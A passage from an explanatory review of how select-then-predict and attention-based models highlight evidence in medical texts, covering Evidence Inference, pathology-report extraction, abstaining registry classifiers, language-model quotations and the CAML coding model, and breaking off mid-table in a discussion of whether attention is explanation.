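where I(X, Z) is the mutual information of X and Z, or how much knowing one reveals about the other, and β sets the balance. Nobody can calculate this directly for long texts, so the researchers derive a cost that a network can learn from:

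cost = −log q(y | selected sentences) + β · Σ KL(pⱼ, π)

The first term is large when the predicting network gives the correct label y a low probability q. In the second, pⱼ is the probability that the selecting network gives to sentence j, and π is the share of sentences that the researchers want, which was 20% for Evidence Inference. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With π at 0.20, the formula gives these charges for a single sentence, before multiplication by β:

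| Probability of selecting the sentence | Charge |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.15 |

The penalty is zero if the network treats every sentence alike, and largest when it is nearly certain that a sentence belongs in the snippet. A penalty that large is worthwhile only if the sentence improves the prediction. Ruling a sentence out also incurs a penalty, which is the main difference from MIT's penalty, which is always lowest for an empty snippet. In practice, with a target of 20%, the bottleneck model selected 20% of the sentences on average, while a model with an ordinary length penalty fell to 10%, even though the researchers had switched that penalty off below the target.

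After training, Paranjape and colleagues select the top 20% of sentences from every text, and Jain and colleagues select 10% of the words. Using a fixed share makes comparisons between methods fair, but it is a crude way to choose what to show a doctor, because it selects the same share of the text whether a result fits into one line or needs three paragraphs.

The share of the text a model may read also affects its accuracy. Paranjape and colleagues varied this share on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against source texts. With longer snippets, the model's answers were more accurate, but the snippets agreed less with the short passages people had marked.

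### Why accuracy falls, and why it can rise

Some of the loss is unavoidable when evidence is scattered. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, attributes the loss to words outside the snippet that are useful but not essential. In one of Lehman and colleagues' examples, the question is whether liraglutide, a diabetes drug, lowered the ratio of proinsulin to insulin compared with rosiglitazone, and the answer is that it did so significantly. The passage that the doctor marked reports greater reductions with liraglutide but doesn't mention significance or give the p-value, which is elsewhere in the article. A model that sees only this passage has to guess whether the difference was significant.

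More often the selector misses the evidence. Paranjape and colleagues checked the passages their word-matching step had picked and found that only 51.8% contained any of the doctors' evidence. For the other half of the questions, even a perfect selector could not have found it. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by using abstracts, which may be why their model lost only 0.05. Using abstracts would not work for the whole dataset, because they contained the doctors' evidence only 40.5% of the time.

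Unstable training can lower accuracy further. When Jain and colleagues trained MIT's method from five different random starting points, its F1 averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. It also tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they had to impose the length afterwards. On Evidence Inference, the version of FRESH that scored 0.68 ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, a wider spread than MIT's method had, although FRESH was steadier across their datasets as a whole, as they claim. The variant that takes scattered words was slightly less accurate, at 0.66, but stayed between 0.64 and 0.70.

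Cutting text can also help, because a weak model does worse with more text. Lehman and colleagues' simplest neural network scored 0.472 with the question alone, but 0.440 when it was also given the whole article, about four thousand words of relevant medical text. Attention, which is meant to let the network give more weight to relevant words, raised the score to 0.508. But even after the researchers had trained the attention weights on the doctors' marks, less than 14% of the total weight fell on the marked evidence. The network also lost much of its ability to find evidence as soon as they then began training it on the answers.

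Newer language models read long articles much better. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) cites scores of 0.86 and 0.87 that Buchmann and colleagues reported in 2024 for models answering from the whole article or from retrieved segments. These were single runs, one of them on just 100 questions, so the exact values are not very reliable, but they are far above the 0.739 that a 2019 network reached when given the evidence. If reading only a few retrieved segments now loses little accuracy on this task, a hospital can choose between the two designs on other grounds. Models can still get part of their score from the question alone. In *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020), an expanded version of the dataset, a classifier that never saw the article scored 0.511.

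### What a small share of marked evidence buys

Doctors' time is expensive, so it matters how much evidence they must mark to train a selector. Paranjape and colleagues trained their model with marked evidence for a quarter of the training examples. MultiRC, in the table below, is a reading-comprehension dataset.

| Dataset | No marks | A quarter marked | All of the text available |
|---|---|---|---|
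| FEVER | 0.847 | 0.888 | 0.895 |
| MultiRC | 0.621 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.463 | 0.467 | 0.521 |

On the two general datasets, a quarter of the marks nearly made up for the text the model could not use, but on the medical one they barely helped. The researchers blame the word-matching step, which is surely a large part of the problem, since marks can't teach a model to select a passage it never receives. The pipeline that scored 0.708 doesn't need that step because it goes through the article sentence by sentence. But it also had all the marks and a network trained on scientific text, so we can't tell from these two results how much a quarter of the marks would help a model that could read the whole article.

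Adding marks helped more in Jain and colleagues' experiments on abstracts, where it improved MIT's method considerably and FRESH a little. This makes sense because a FRESH selector already learns from word scores, while MIT's generator learns only from the final answer. A hospital that wants to train a selector on its own records should make sure the evidence reaches the selector before paying doctors to mark it.

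### A comma for yes, a full stop for no

All of these losses lower the measured accuracy. Select-then-predict models can also fail in a way that leaves it unchanged or even raises it.

Suppose a hospital trains a generator and an encoder to detect lymphovascular invasion. The generator reads the whole report, so it can learn to recognise vessel invasion. It then selects a comma if the report is positive and a full stop if it is negative, since nearly every report contains both. The encoder learns that a comma means "present" and a full stop means "absent", and its predictions are excellent, but the highlighted punctuation gives the doctor no evidence for them.

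The training loss from the previous section even favours this outcome. With the same penalties as before, selecting a single comma adds 0.01 for the selection and 0.04 for the two switches. If the encoder is almost certain of the right answer, the total is 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the phrase about tumour cells in a space lined by endothelium.

The highlight is also faithful in the narrow sense, because the encoder read only the comma. Its sufficiency is close to perfect.

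Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this problem degeneration and trace it to the way the two networks cooperate. Both get credit for the same correct predictions, and neither loses anything if the selected words are meaningless. The researchers' repair is a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words that the generator left out. The generator now has to help the encoder and frustrate the third network, so it pays an extra penalty of

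max(0, encoder's loss − third network's loss + h)

where h is the margin by which the third network should do worse. Take h = 1 and measure each loss as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The probabilities are invented.

| Selected words | Encoder's probability of "present" | Third network's probability | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comma | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
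| The phrase about tumour cells | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

If the generator selects the comma, the phrase about tumour cells stays in the leftover text, where the third network easily finds it. The generator is penalised unless it selects the real evidence, which removes that evidence from the text the third network reads.

Yu and colleagues tested this on beer reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance. They first made collusion easier by using a generator that predicts the label before it selects any words. The encoder classified 87.0% of reviews correctly from the snippets, compared with 87.1% from the full text. But a separate network got 85.8% right from the leftover words, so the generator had left out most of the real evidence. When they added the third network to training, the encoder's accuracy fell to 85.3%, and accuracy from the leftovers fell to 73.6%. On full reviews, where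 annotators had marked the sentences about appearance, adding the third network raised the share of selected words in those sentences from 68% to 86%.

That trade-off is good, at least for beer reviews, but it could be worse for medical text, which repeats its findings. The repair pushes the generator to select every statement of a finding, since the third network needs only one leftover statement to make its prediction. In an article with five passages for each question, either the highlights would become much longer or the length limit would stop the generator from ever satisfying the penalty. A doctor who wants to check one finding may prefer one good sentence.

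FRESH removes part of the danger more simply. Its selector gets no feedback from the final network, so training can't produce a code shared between the two. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method still can't explain why the selector chose a particular snippet.

### False patterns in clean data

Models are known to pick up accidental patterns in their training data, like the pathologist's "see comment" in the earlier example. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that a select-then-predict model can create such patterns even if the data contain none. For example, full stops are equally common in positive and negative reports, so their presence in a report carries no information about the label. But if the generator happens to select them more often from negative reports, a selected full stop becomes evidence of a negative label. The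 encoder learns to use this evidence, and its correct predictions reward the generator for selecting still more full stops from negative reports.

In one experiment they trained a generator only to keep its selections short, so it picked 10% of each beer review more or less at random. An encoder trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy in training. A network trained on full reviews managed only about 58% on the same fragments, which is close to chance, so the fragments contained little real opinion. The first encoder did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised its training examples. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the generator and encoder had developed a code, but it shows that an encoder can do well in training even when the selected words mean little, and the generator learns from that success.

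Their repair also adds a third network, but this one is an "attacker" that searches each text for a selection that makes the encoder give the wrong answer. In a positive report, for example, it would select a full stop that leads the encoder to answer "absent". The researchers then train the encoder to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative by giving both answers a probability of one half. After enough training, punctuation no longer affects the encoder's answer, so the generator has to select text that does. Liu and colleagues report clear improvements over other recent methods on six text datasets, and results comparable to or better than those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model.

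The method relies on the attacker finding meaningless patterns rather than real evidence for the other answer. That assumption could fail for pathology reports. In the MIT excerpt with separate entries for lymphatic and blood vessels, an attacker could select the "Not identified" entry, and the encoder would then learn to ignore wording it needs in other reports.

The experiments behind both repairs don't show whether they work on medical text. Yu and colleagues used beer reviews, questions from the AskUbuntu forum and a task of classifying the relationship between two things in a sentence. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on beer reviews and illustrated their method with hotel reviews. Meanwhile, work on clinical trial reports has continued in another direction. For example, *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) uses the doctors' marks in Evidence Inference 2.0 to train a search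 model to recognize which passages count as evidence.

Pathology may well be more exposed to collusion than the original beer experiment was, because MIT tested its highlights on beer ratings but its pathology reports were labelled only "present" or "absent". Yu and colleagues point out that a model predicting a rating on a continuous scale gets finer feedback than one choosing between two classes, and is less likely to settle on a code. Their version of MIT's method placed 90% of its selected words in the right sentences when it predicted ratings, and 86% when it predicted only "positive" or "negative".

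## Pathology reports since then: marked lines, cancer registries and language models

The Evidence Inference models usually lost accuracy when they could read only a snippet. With pathology reports, researchers have also used evidence to make a model more accurate, by giving it the location of the relevant text.

### Relevance scores for a finding nobody has labelled

*Aspect-augmented Adversarial Networks for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2017) fully describes the method in Barzilay's slides for applying what a model learned about one finding to another that has no labels. This is possible because words such as "identified" mean much the same thing for both findings.

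The model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small network scores the sentence for relevance to one finding. The network learns from up to three names per finding. A sentence that contains one of the names counts as 1, and a sentence that contains only the names of other findings counts as 0. The model then combines the sentences into one vector for the report:

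report vector = Σ rᵢxᵢ / Σ rᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector of sentence i and rᵢ its relevance score. If one sentence scores 0.9, another 0.1 and the rest 0, the first makes up 90% of the report vector.

A classifier trained on the labels for the first finding then classifies the vectors for the second. To make the two kinds of vector comparable, the researchers add an adversary, a network trained to predict which finding a vector belongs to, and train the rest of the model to make those predictions fail. This tends to remove useful information too, so they also train the model to reconstruct the words of each sentence, which raised average accuracy from 86.2% to 91.2%.

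They tested four findings on 500 reports, transferring from each finding to each of the other three.

| Version | Average accuracy over twelve transfers |
|---|---|
| Full model | 91.2% |
| Without the adversary | 71.0% |
| Without relevance scores | 64.2% |
| Trained directly on labels for the finding | 96.9% |

(The individual scores in the paper average 73.7% without the adversary and 62.1% without relevance scores, so two of the printed averages seem slightly off, but the ranking stays the same.) The full model makes about nine errors in 100 reports, compared with three for direct training. That accuracy is good enough to find reports for a person to read, but poor for filling a database column.

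The relevance scores matter so much because knowing one finding in a pathology report does little to predict another. Without them, a model processes the report the same way for both findings and tends to give the same answer for both. In hotel reviews, where ratings for room quality and cleanliness have a correlation of 0.81, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.3% without the scores.

A doctor could use the highest-scoring sentences as highlights, but the researchers measured only the accuracy of the labels, not whether these sentences were the right ones. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of keywords in only one pathology transfer, and accuracy fell sharply when they used fewer.

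### Lines marked by annotators

People who label reports have to find the relevant line anyway, so they can mark it with little extra work. Altieri, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Enriched Annotations for Tumor Attribute Classification from Pathology Reports*, tried this on 250 colon cancer and 250 kidney cancer reports from the University of California, San Francisco. For each attribute, such as tumour grade or lymphovascular invasion, the annotator chose a label and highlighted one place that supported it. If the report had a synoptic comment, a checklist-style summary, the annotator marked the line there. Marking added about 20% to the time per report, and most of that extra time was spent on a drop-down menu.

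The model works in two stages:

1. A classifier scores every line for relevance to the attribute, using the words and short phrases in it.
2. The program keeps between one and five of the highest-scoring lines and weights them by their scores. A second, simpler classifier predicts the label from these lines alone.

The researchers train the first stage on the annotators' marks. They train the second stage separately, as in FRESH, so the first stage cannot learn to pass hidden signals to it.

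Each cell of the table gives two scores, the first for boosting, the most accurate of the methods that use the whole report, and the second for the model with marked lines. Micro-F1 gives every report equal weight, while macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Labelled reports | Colon, micro-F1 | Colon, macro-F1 | Kidney, micro-F1 | Kidney, macro-F1 |
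|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.69 → 0.80 | 0.32 → 0.50 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.37 → 0.48 |
| 64 | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.46 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| 128 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.57 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| 186 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.54 → 0.56 |

The gain is largest with few reports and for rare labels, where a classifier is least able to learn which of a thousand words matter. With 32 marked colon reports, the model does about as well as boosting with 64 unmarked ones. Each marked report takes 1.2 times the effort, so half as many take 60% of the work, which is the basis for the researchers' estimate of a 40% reduction. For kidney cancer, the advantage in micro-F1 disappears by 128 reports.

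Altieri and colleagues also gave the second stage the lines that the annotators had marked. This raised micro-F1 by at most 0.01 on colon reports and by 0.03 to 0.05 on kidney reports, whereas the doctors' marks had added about 0.2 on Evidence Inference. The right line is evidently much easier to find in a pathology report, which is shorter than a trial article and often has a synoptic comment.

Of 79 errors, the researchers traced only ten to irrelevant lines. Another 24 came from reports with more than one correct label, such as "grade 1-2", and in 15 cases the annotator's label was wrong and the model's was correct. In one error, the model selected a line that said the tumour would be grade 2 but was unclassifiable after treatment, but its label did not reflect the second part. A doctor who saw that line beside the label could have corrected the label. The researchers argue that clinicians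 can easily verify predictions in this way, but they did not test this with clinicians.

### A registry classifier that can decline to answer

A cancer registry collects data on every case in its region. According to *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, registrars each process hundreds of cases a year, spending several hours on each, and researchers wait up to three years for the combined data. The US National Cancer Institute's registry programme, SEER, wants to automate part of this work but requires accuracy above 97%.

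Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, study a model that tries to meet this target by leaving difficult reports to people. They trained and evaluated it on 1.04 million reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. It predicts five things about a tumour, including its site and its histology (the type of cancer seen under the microscope), and for each of them it has an additional option, "abstain". The cost for one prediction is

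cost = (1 − a) · C + α · log(1 / (1 − a))

Here a is the probability that the model puts on abstaining. C is the ordinary penalty for a poor prediction, the negative logarithm of the share that the correct label gets among the real labels. The weight α sets the price of abstaining. With α at 0.5 and invented shares, the costs are:

| Share of the correct label | C | Cost with a = 0 | Cost with a = 0.5 |
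|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.95 |

Abstaining lowers the loss only if C is greater than α. During training, the program adjusts α for each task until accuracy on the reports the model labels is close to 97.5%.

| Task | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy with abstaining | Reports left unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 91.8% | 97.6% | 17.5% |
| Histology | 78.6% | 97.5% | 78.5% |
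| Site within the organ | 68.7% | 97.5% | 72.0% |
| Side of the body | 91.7% | 97.6% | 21.5% |
| Behaviour (such as invasive or in situ) | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.3% |
| All five together | 52.2% | 97.5% | 87.3% |

The model meets the target, but it completes all five entries for only about one report in eight. Its accuracy also comes mostly from common cancers. It never assigned the label "mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma". It abstained on 94.1% of the breast cancer reports with this label and misclassified the rest. A registry that accepted all the model's answers would record no such tumours among the reports it classified.

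### Words behind the errors in thousands of reports

To find out why the model abstained so often on histology, Dhaubhadel and colleagues first computed a post-hoc explanation for each report. They measured how sensitive the model's output was to each word and combined this with the word's vector to get a weight, which is positive if the word supports the predicted label and negative if it counts against it. Computing the weights takes one or two seconds per report. LIME, a better-known method that runs the model on altered copies of a text, needed 50,000 copies and several minutes to give stable results.

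They then added up the weights of each word within a report and put the totals in a table, with a row for each report and a column for each word. There were about 13,000 reports each for lung and breast cancer. They used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which the rows of a table differ most, to plot each report as a point.

In the lung cancer plot, reports in which "squamous" is the only word naming a type of cancer form a narrow ray, and reports that also contain "small" or "non-small" lie beside it. When the model gives a wrong answer for a report on the ray, the likely cause is a doubtful registry label, because the label names a different type of cancer from the text. Beside the ray, the likely cause is conflicting evidence in the report. The researchers read all 29 reports that the model had wrongly labelled squamous without abstaining, and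 found that they fitted this interpretation.

Some conflicts are only apparent. In one report, a tumour is "squamous carcinoma" in the diagnosis and "non-small cell carcinoma" in a quick assessment made during the biopsy. Both labels are right, since squamous carcinoma is a kind of non-small cell carcinoma, but the model is trained as if they were unrelated.

A highlight in a single report can look right even when the training label is wrong for that report. One breast report describes invasive ductal carcinoma, and the model answered "ductal". A doctor who checked that answer against the report would accept it, but the registry's label was mixed ductal and lobular. Registrars combine several sources, and every report on a tumour gets the same label, so the lobular part may be in another document.

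The plot is meant for the people who train the model. It is of little use to a doctor considering one patient, because adding up the weights discards the sentences the words came from. Dhaubhadel and colleagues suggest removing reports with doubtful labels from the training data, and reducing the penalty when the model confuses a type of cancer with a broader type that includes it. They have not yet shown that either change improves the model.

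### Language models and their quotations

Language models can extract findings without labelled training reports. In *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a model that a hospital can run itself, extracted 51 features from 111 British reports about as accurately as a trained annotator. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) found similar results in English, Dutch and Czech for clearly defined fields such as tumour location. Both the models and the human annotators did worse on fields that depend on context, such as the reason for the request.

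Some results from 2026 are higher, though the fields and answer keys differ. McPhaul, Kreimeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*, tested a commercial system that runs GPT-4.1 mini. Its accuracy averaged 96.7% on 330 pancreatic cancer reports. With the same instructions, it averaged 93.7% on 34 breast cancer reports. A trained research specialist prepared the pancreatic answer key, and a second person independently checked a tenth of it.

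*Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.0% on many more fields and ten types of cancer, using a model that runs on a single workstation graphics card. Two pathologists wrote the answer key and a third settled their disagreements. The pathologists could see the model's draft answers, which might have influenced them, so they also annotated 196 of the reports without the drafts, and agreement was almost the same.

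*Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (Mallick and Roy, 2026) reports the highest score. The study used 1,113 reports on cancers of the mouth and a hospital database checked by a clinician and a pathologist. The language model GLM-5.3-flash got 98.6% of the entries right, but with 25 fields per report, it got every entry right for only 73.3% of the reports. Someone who needs fully correct records still has to find the errors in about a quarter of them, and a quotation beside each entry would make that much faster.

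All of these figures are for the extracted values. A correct value can come with a useless quotation, so quotations need to be scored separately. Some researchers ask models for quotations without studying the quotations themselves. In *Report Supervision* (2026), for example, Llama 3.1 70B returns the details of each tumour, along with supporting quotes and a justification in its own words. The tumour details then help to train a model that outlines tumours in scans.

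Ge and Qiu (2026), in *One state, many questions*, report how often a language model's quotations from pathology reports were imperfect. They needed labels for a system that answers questions about microscope slides, so they had the model fill in 17 fields from 8,138 reports in TCGA, a public collection of cancer data. The model had to give a word-for-word quotation for every value, and a program searched the report for that quotation. In each batch, 1% to 2% of the records had imperfect quotations, which the researchers repaired or dropped. One record can hold many quotations, so the share of imperfect quotations was probably lower.

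This shows that a current model can copy text reliably, but not that the copied text supports the value. If a model answers "present" and quotes "suspicious for lymphovascular invasion", the quotation still passes. As a second check, Ge and Qiu had another language model independently extract values from 320 reports. Where both models gave a value, they agreed in at least 97% of reports on every field and contradicted each other in eight of 1,100 comparisons. That is reassuring about the values, although two language models may well misread the same phrase in the same way. Ge and Qiu don't mention having a pathologist read the quotations.

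### When there is nothing to highlight

When a pathologist writes "No lymphovascular invasion is identified", the model can highlight that sentence as evidence, and highlighting the whole sentence keeps the "No". If the report never mentions lymphovascular invasion, the model has nothing to highlight, and "absent" would be the wrong entry because the pathologist may not have looked for it.

How often a feature goes unmentioned depends on where the reports come from. Only 24 of Mallick and Roy's 1,113 reports did not mention lymphovascular invasion, while 709 stated that it was absent. In Ge and Qiu's collection, 37% of the reports had no value for lymphovascular invasion and 82% had none for invasion along nerves. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract Prognostic Pathology Features in Ewing Sarcoma* lists one tumour marker as "not specified" for 765 of 930 patients.

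| Design | The report denies the finding | The report never mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT's generator and encoder | Selects words, possibly without the "no" | Still answers "present" or "absent" |
| Relevance scores | Gives the sentence a high weight | Still answers "present" or "absent" |
| Marked lines | Selects the line | Can answer "not reported", but still selects a line |
| Abstaining registry classifier | Gives each word a weight | Abstains or guesses |
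| Language model with quotations | Quotes the sentence | Leaves the field empty |

The formula for the relevance scores makes it hard to detect when a report doesn't mention a finding. It divides by the sum of the scores, so the classifier receives the same report vector from three barely relevant sentences with scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 as it would if their scores were 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Altieri and colleagues don't divide by the sum, so lines with low scores keep their low weight, and the second classifier can learn to output "not reported" when it receives only such lines. The doctor would still see a highlighted line, but an irrelevant line beside "not reported" at least suggests that the model found nothing better.

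The registry classifier can abstain when a report lacks the information it needs, but it abstains in the same way on contradictory reports and rare cancers, so a registrar can't tell why it abstained. It also sometimes assigns labels without evidence in the text. It correctly labelled some breast cancer reports as ductal even though they contained none of the words "ductal", "lobular" or "mixed". Ductal was the most likely label because ductal carcinoma accounts for 73% of the breast reports.

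Language models also have difficulty when a report does not mention a field. Chow and colleagues' system was 77.5% accurate on 242 reports from TCGA, and 88.0% accurate when they left out fields that the older reports do not cover.

Mallick and Roy found a particularly clear failure in Tev1, a small "decision model" that picks an answer from a fixed list and gives a probability, but writes no text and so can't quote the report. In 532 of their reports, the surgeon had removed no bone. Tev1 labelled all of these "not involved", which implies that a pathologist had examined the bone and found no cancer in it. It never chose "bone not resected". Its answers on bone were right only half the time, yet it gave them an average probability of 0.845. Mallick and Roy suggest, but have not yet tested, asking whether the surgeon removed the structure, or whether the report gives the measurement, before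 asking for the value.

Requiring a quotation for every value makes it harder for a model to invent a finding, but doesn't help when the model overlooks one, because an empty field has no quotation to check. In Ge and Qiu's comparison, the two models rarely contradicted each other. When they disagreed, usually one gave a value and the other gave none. A hospital could run two models and have someone read the report wherever only one of them found something. If both models miss the same sentence, only a person who reads the whole report will find it.

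## Attention highlights for diagnosis codes, and the dispute over what they show

A pathology database may have 20 or 50 columns, but a hospital coding a stay must choose among thousands of ICD codes. Each code needs its own snippet, because a line that supports a diabetes code doesn't help someone check a code for heart failure. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), a model that takes a discharge summary, gives a probability for each of 8,922 codes, and can highlight the phrase it weighted most heavily for any one of them.

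Like MIT's generator and encoder, CAML learns without marked evidence. But it predicts from the whole summary, up to 2,500 words, not only from the phrase it highlights.

### A separate set of weights for each code

CAML first turns each word into a vector of 100 numbers. A filter then moves along the text and turns every run of ten words into a new vector of 50 numbers. Call the vector at position n hₙ. Each code has a vector of its own, u, which the model compares with every position to get a score. It converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

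αₙ = exp(u · hₙ) / Σⱼ exp(u · hⱼ)

The weights determine how much each position contributes to an average, v, and the model calculates the probability of the code from that average:

v = Σ αₙhₙ

probability = σ(β · v + b)

The model also learns the numbers β and b for each code, and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Take an invented summary with only three positions and vectors of only two numbers. The first number is high for text about diabetes and the second for text about the heart. The vector u is (1, 0) for the diabetes code and (0, 1) for the heart failure code. (Metformin is a diabetes drug, and the ejection fraction is the share of its blood that a heart chamber pumps out with each beat.)

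| Phrase | Vector | Weight for diabetes | Weight for heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "history of diabetes" | (2, 0) | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| "takes metformin" | (1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| "reduced ejection fraction" | (0, 2) | 0.09 | 0.79 |

For diabetes the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first number in the weighted average is 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 1, or 1.58. If β is (2, 0) and b is −1, the probability of the diabetes code is σ(2 × 1.58 − 1), or 0.90. The model would highlight "history of diabetes" for diabetes and "reduced ejection fraction" for heart failure.

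A third of the weight for diabetes lies outside the highlighted phrase. In a real summary of 1,500 words, the top phrase may have a much smaller share. The weight also determines only how much a phrase counts, not whether it raises or lowers the score for the code. Position n adds αₙ(β · hₙ) to that score, and this can be negative, so the most heavily weighted phrase can make the code less likely.

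### Accuracy with and without attention

Mullenbach and colleagues trained CAML on 47,724 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and tested it on 3,372 others. They compared it with a convolutional network without attention, which keeps only the highest value each filter produces anywhere in the text. This gives the network a single vector for the whole summary, which it uses to predict all 8,922 codes.

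| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Precision among the top eight codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.272 | 0.011 | 0.542 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.581 |
| CAML | 0.539 | 0.088 | 0.709 |

On average, 5.7 of the eight codes that CAML ranks as most likely match the hospital's, compared with 4.6 for the network without attention. The attention that produces CAML's snippets also makes it more accurate, whereas models on Evidence Inference usually lost accuracy when they had to predict from a snippet. CAML can gain accuracy because it still uses the whole summary, and attention lets it weight the text differently for each code.

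The two networks also differed in other settings, such as the number of words the filter covers (ten for CAML and four for the other), so attention may not account for the whole gain. On a smaller task with only the 50 most common codes, the network without attention scored slightly higher, with a micro-F1 of 0.625 to CAML's 0.614. Mullenbach and colleagues had reused the settings they tuned for the full set of codes. They expected CAML to improve with new ones, and *Parameter Selection* (2021) confirms that it does. With properly tuned settings, CAML scored about 0.68 and the network without attention about 0.66, and CAML scored higher from each of three random starting points.

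The macro-F1 of 0.088 is low because CAML seldom gets rare codes right. A system that predicted the 500 most common codes perfectly and never predicted any others would score only 0.052, although its micro-F1 would be 0.842. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023) shows that earlier studies calculated macro-F1 in a way that made it too low, and that correcting this doubles the score. Even so, CAML is unlikely to help coders much with unusual diagnoses, which are often the ones where a highlight would save the most searching.

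All these scores treat the hospital's codes as correct, but *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020) estimates that the most frequent codes are under-coded by up to 35%. If CAML predicts a code the hospital didn't assign and highlights a sentence that clearly supports it, the hospital may have missed the code.

### One physician and 100 codes

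To test the highlights, Mullenbach and colleagues showed one physician four snippets for each of 100 randomly sampled predicted codes. The snippets came from CAML, from the network without attention, from logistic regression and from a simple text-similarity method, but the physician didn't know which was which. Each snippet contained the four words the system ranked highest and five more on either side. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code, and could mark especially good ones as "highly informative".

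The text-similarity method compares every four-word sequence in the summary with the code's official description, gives rare words more weight, and picks the closest match. It doesn't use the predicting model.

| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Text similarity | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

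CAML and text similarity are practically tied, and 100 codes are too few to show which is better. Text similarity also had an advantage, because the researchers left out cases in which no phrase in the summary resembled the code's description, about 12% of the summary-code pairs in the test set. If the method had failed on 12% of the sample, its score would have been about 42 instead of 48.

Mullenbach and colleagues call CAML's explanations satisfactory, which is generous given that the physician rejected at least 32 of its 100 snippets. The total is 54 if the 46 informative snippets include the 22 highly informative ones, which the paper doesn't make clear.

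The test measured plausibility, and text similarity, with no claim to faithfulness, did just as well on it as CAML.

For the code "Systolic heart failure, unspecified", CAML highlighted a passage about moderate to severe mitral regurgitation (a leaking heart valve). The physician did not rate it informative. Leaking valves and heart failure often occur together, so CAML may have learned a real association, but a patient can have one without the other. The text-similarity method selected a line about normal systolic pressure in the pulmonary artery, apparently because it shares the word "systolic" with the code's description.

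Logistic regression, the least accurate of the three models, selected "pump systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo", which the physician rated highly informative. "Ef" stands for ejection fraction. The number after "of" is missing because the researchers removed everything that contained no letters before training. A doctor checking this code would want to see that number, so a hospital should display the original text rather than the version prepared for the model.

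### The case against attention as an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights usually don't show why a model made its prediction. Their argument rests on two premises about what a faithful explanation would have to do:

1. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters to the model.
2. If the weights had been on different words, the prediction should have been different. If it would have stayed the same, the other words explain it equally well.

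They tested both on a range of tasks, two of which used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. In one, the model had to tell whether a summary had the code for diabetes, and in the other, whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and carries information along, so the vector at any position can depend on every word in the summary.

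To test the first premise, they compared the attention weights with two other measures: how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's vector, and how much it changes when the word is deleted. On the MIMIC tasks, the average correlations (Kendall's tau) were between 0.38 and 0.47. A value of 0.4 means that attention and the other measure agree on which word matters more in about 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, attention's correlation with the first measure was 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia.

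These correlations cover every word in summaries of about 2,000 words. Most of those words are irrelevant, and a doctor sees only the few with the highest weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that agreement could be strong for those few, so low correlations are a fairly weak reason to distrust a highlight.

Their tests of the second premise are more troubling. They kept the trained network as it was, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often tiny, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In every dataset, they found very different weights within that limit for many texts. In a negative film review, for example, the model had put much of its weight on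 "waste", but it gave the same prediction when that weight was on "was".

The invented summary shows how this can happen. In the first version below, each vector depends only on its own phrase, as before. In the second, the network has spread information from the mention of diabetes across the text, so the first numbers of the three vectors are 1.6, 1.5 and 1.6.

| Weights on the three phrases | Each vector depends on its own phrase | Each vector depends on the whole text |
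|---|---|---|
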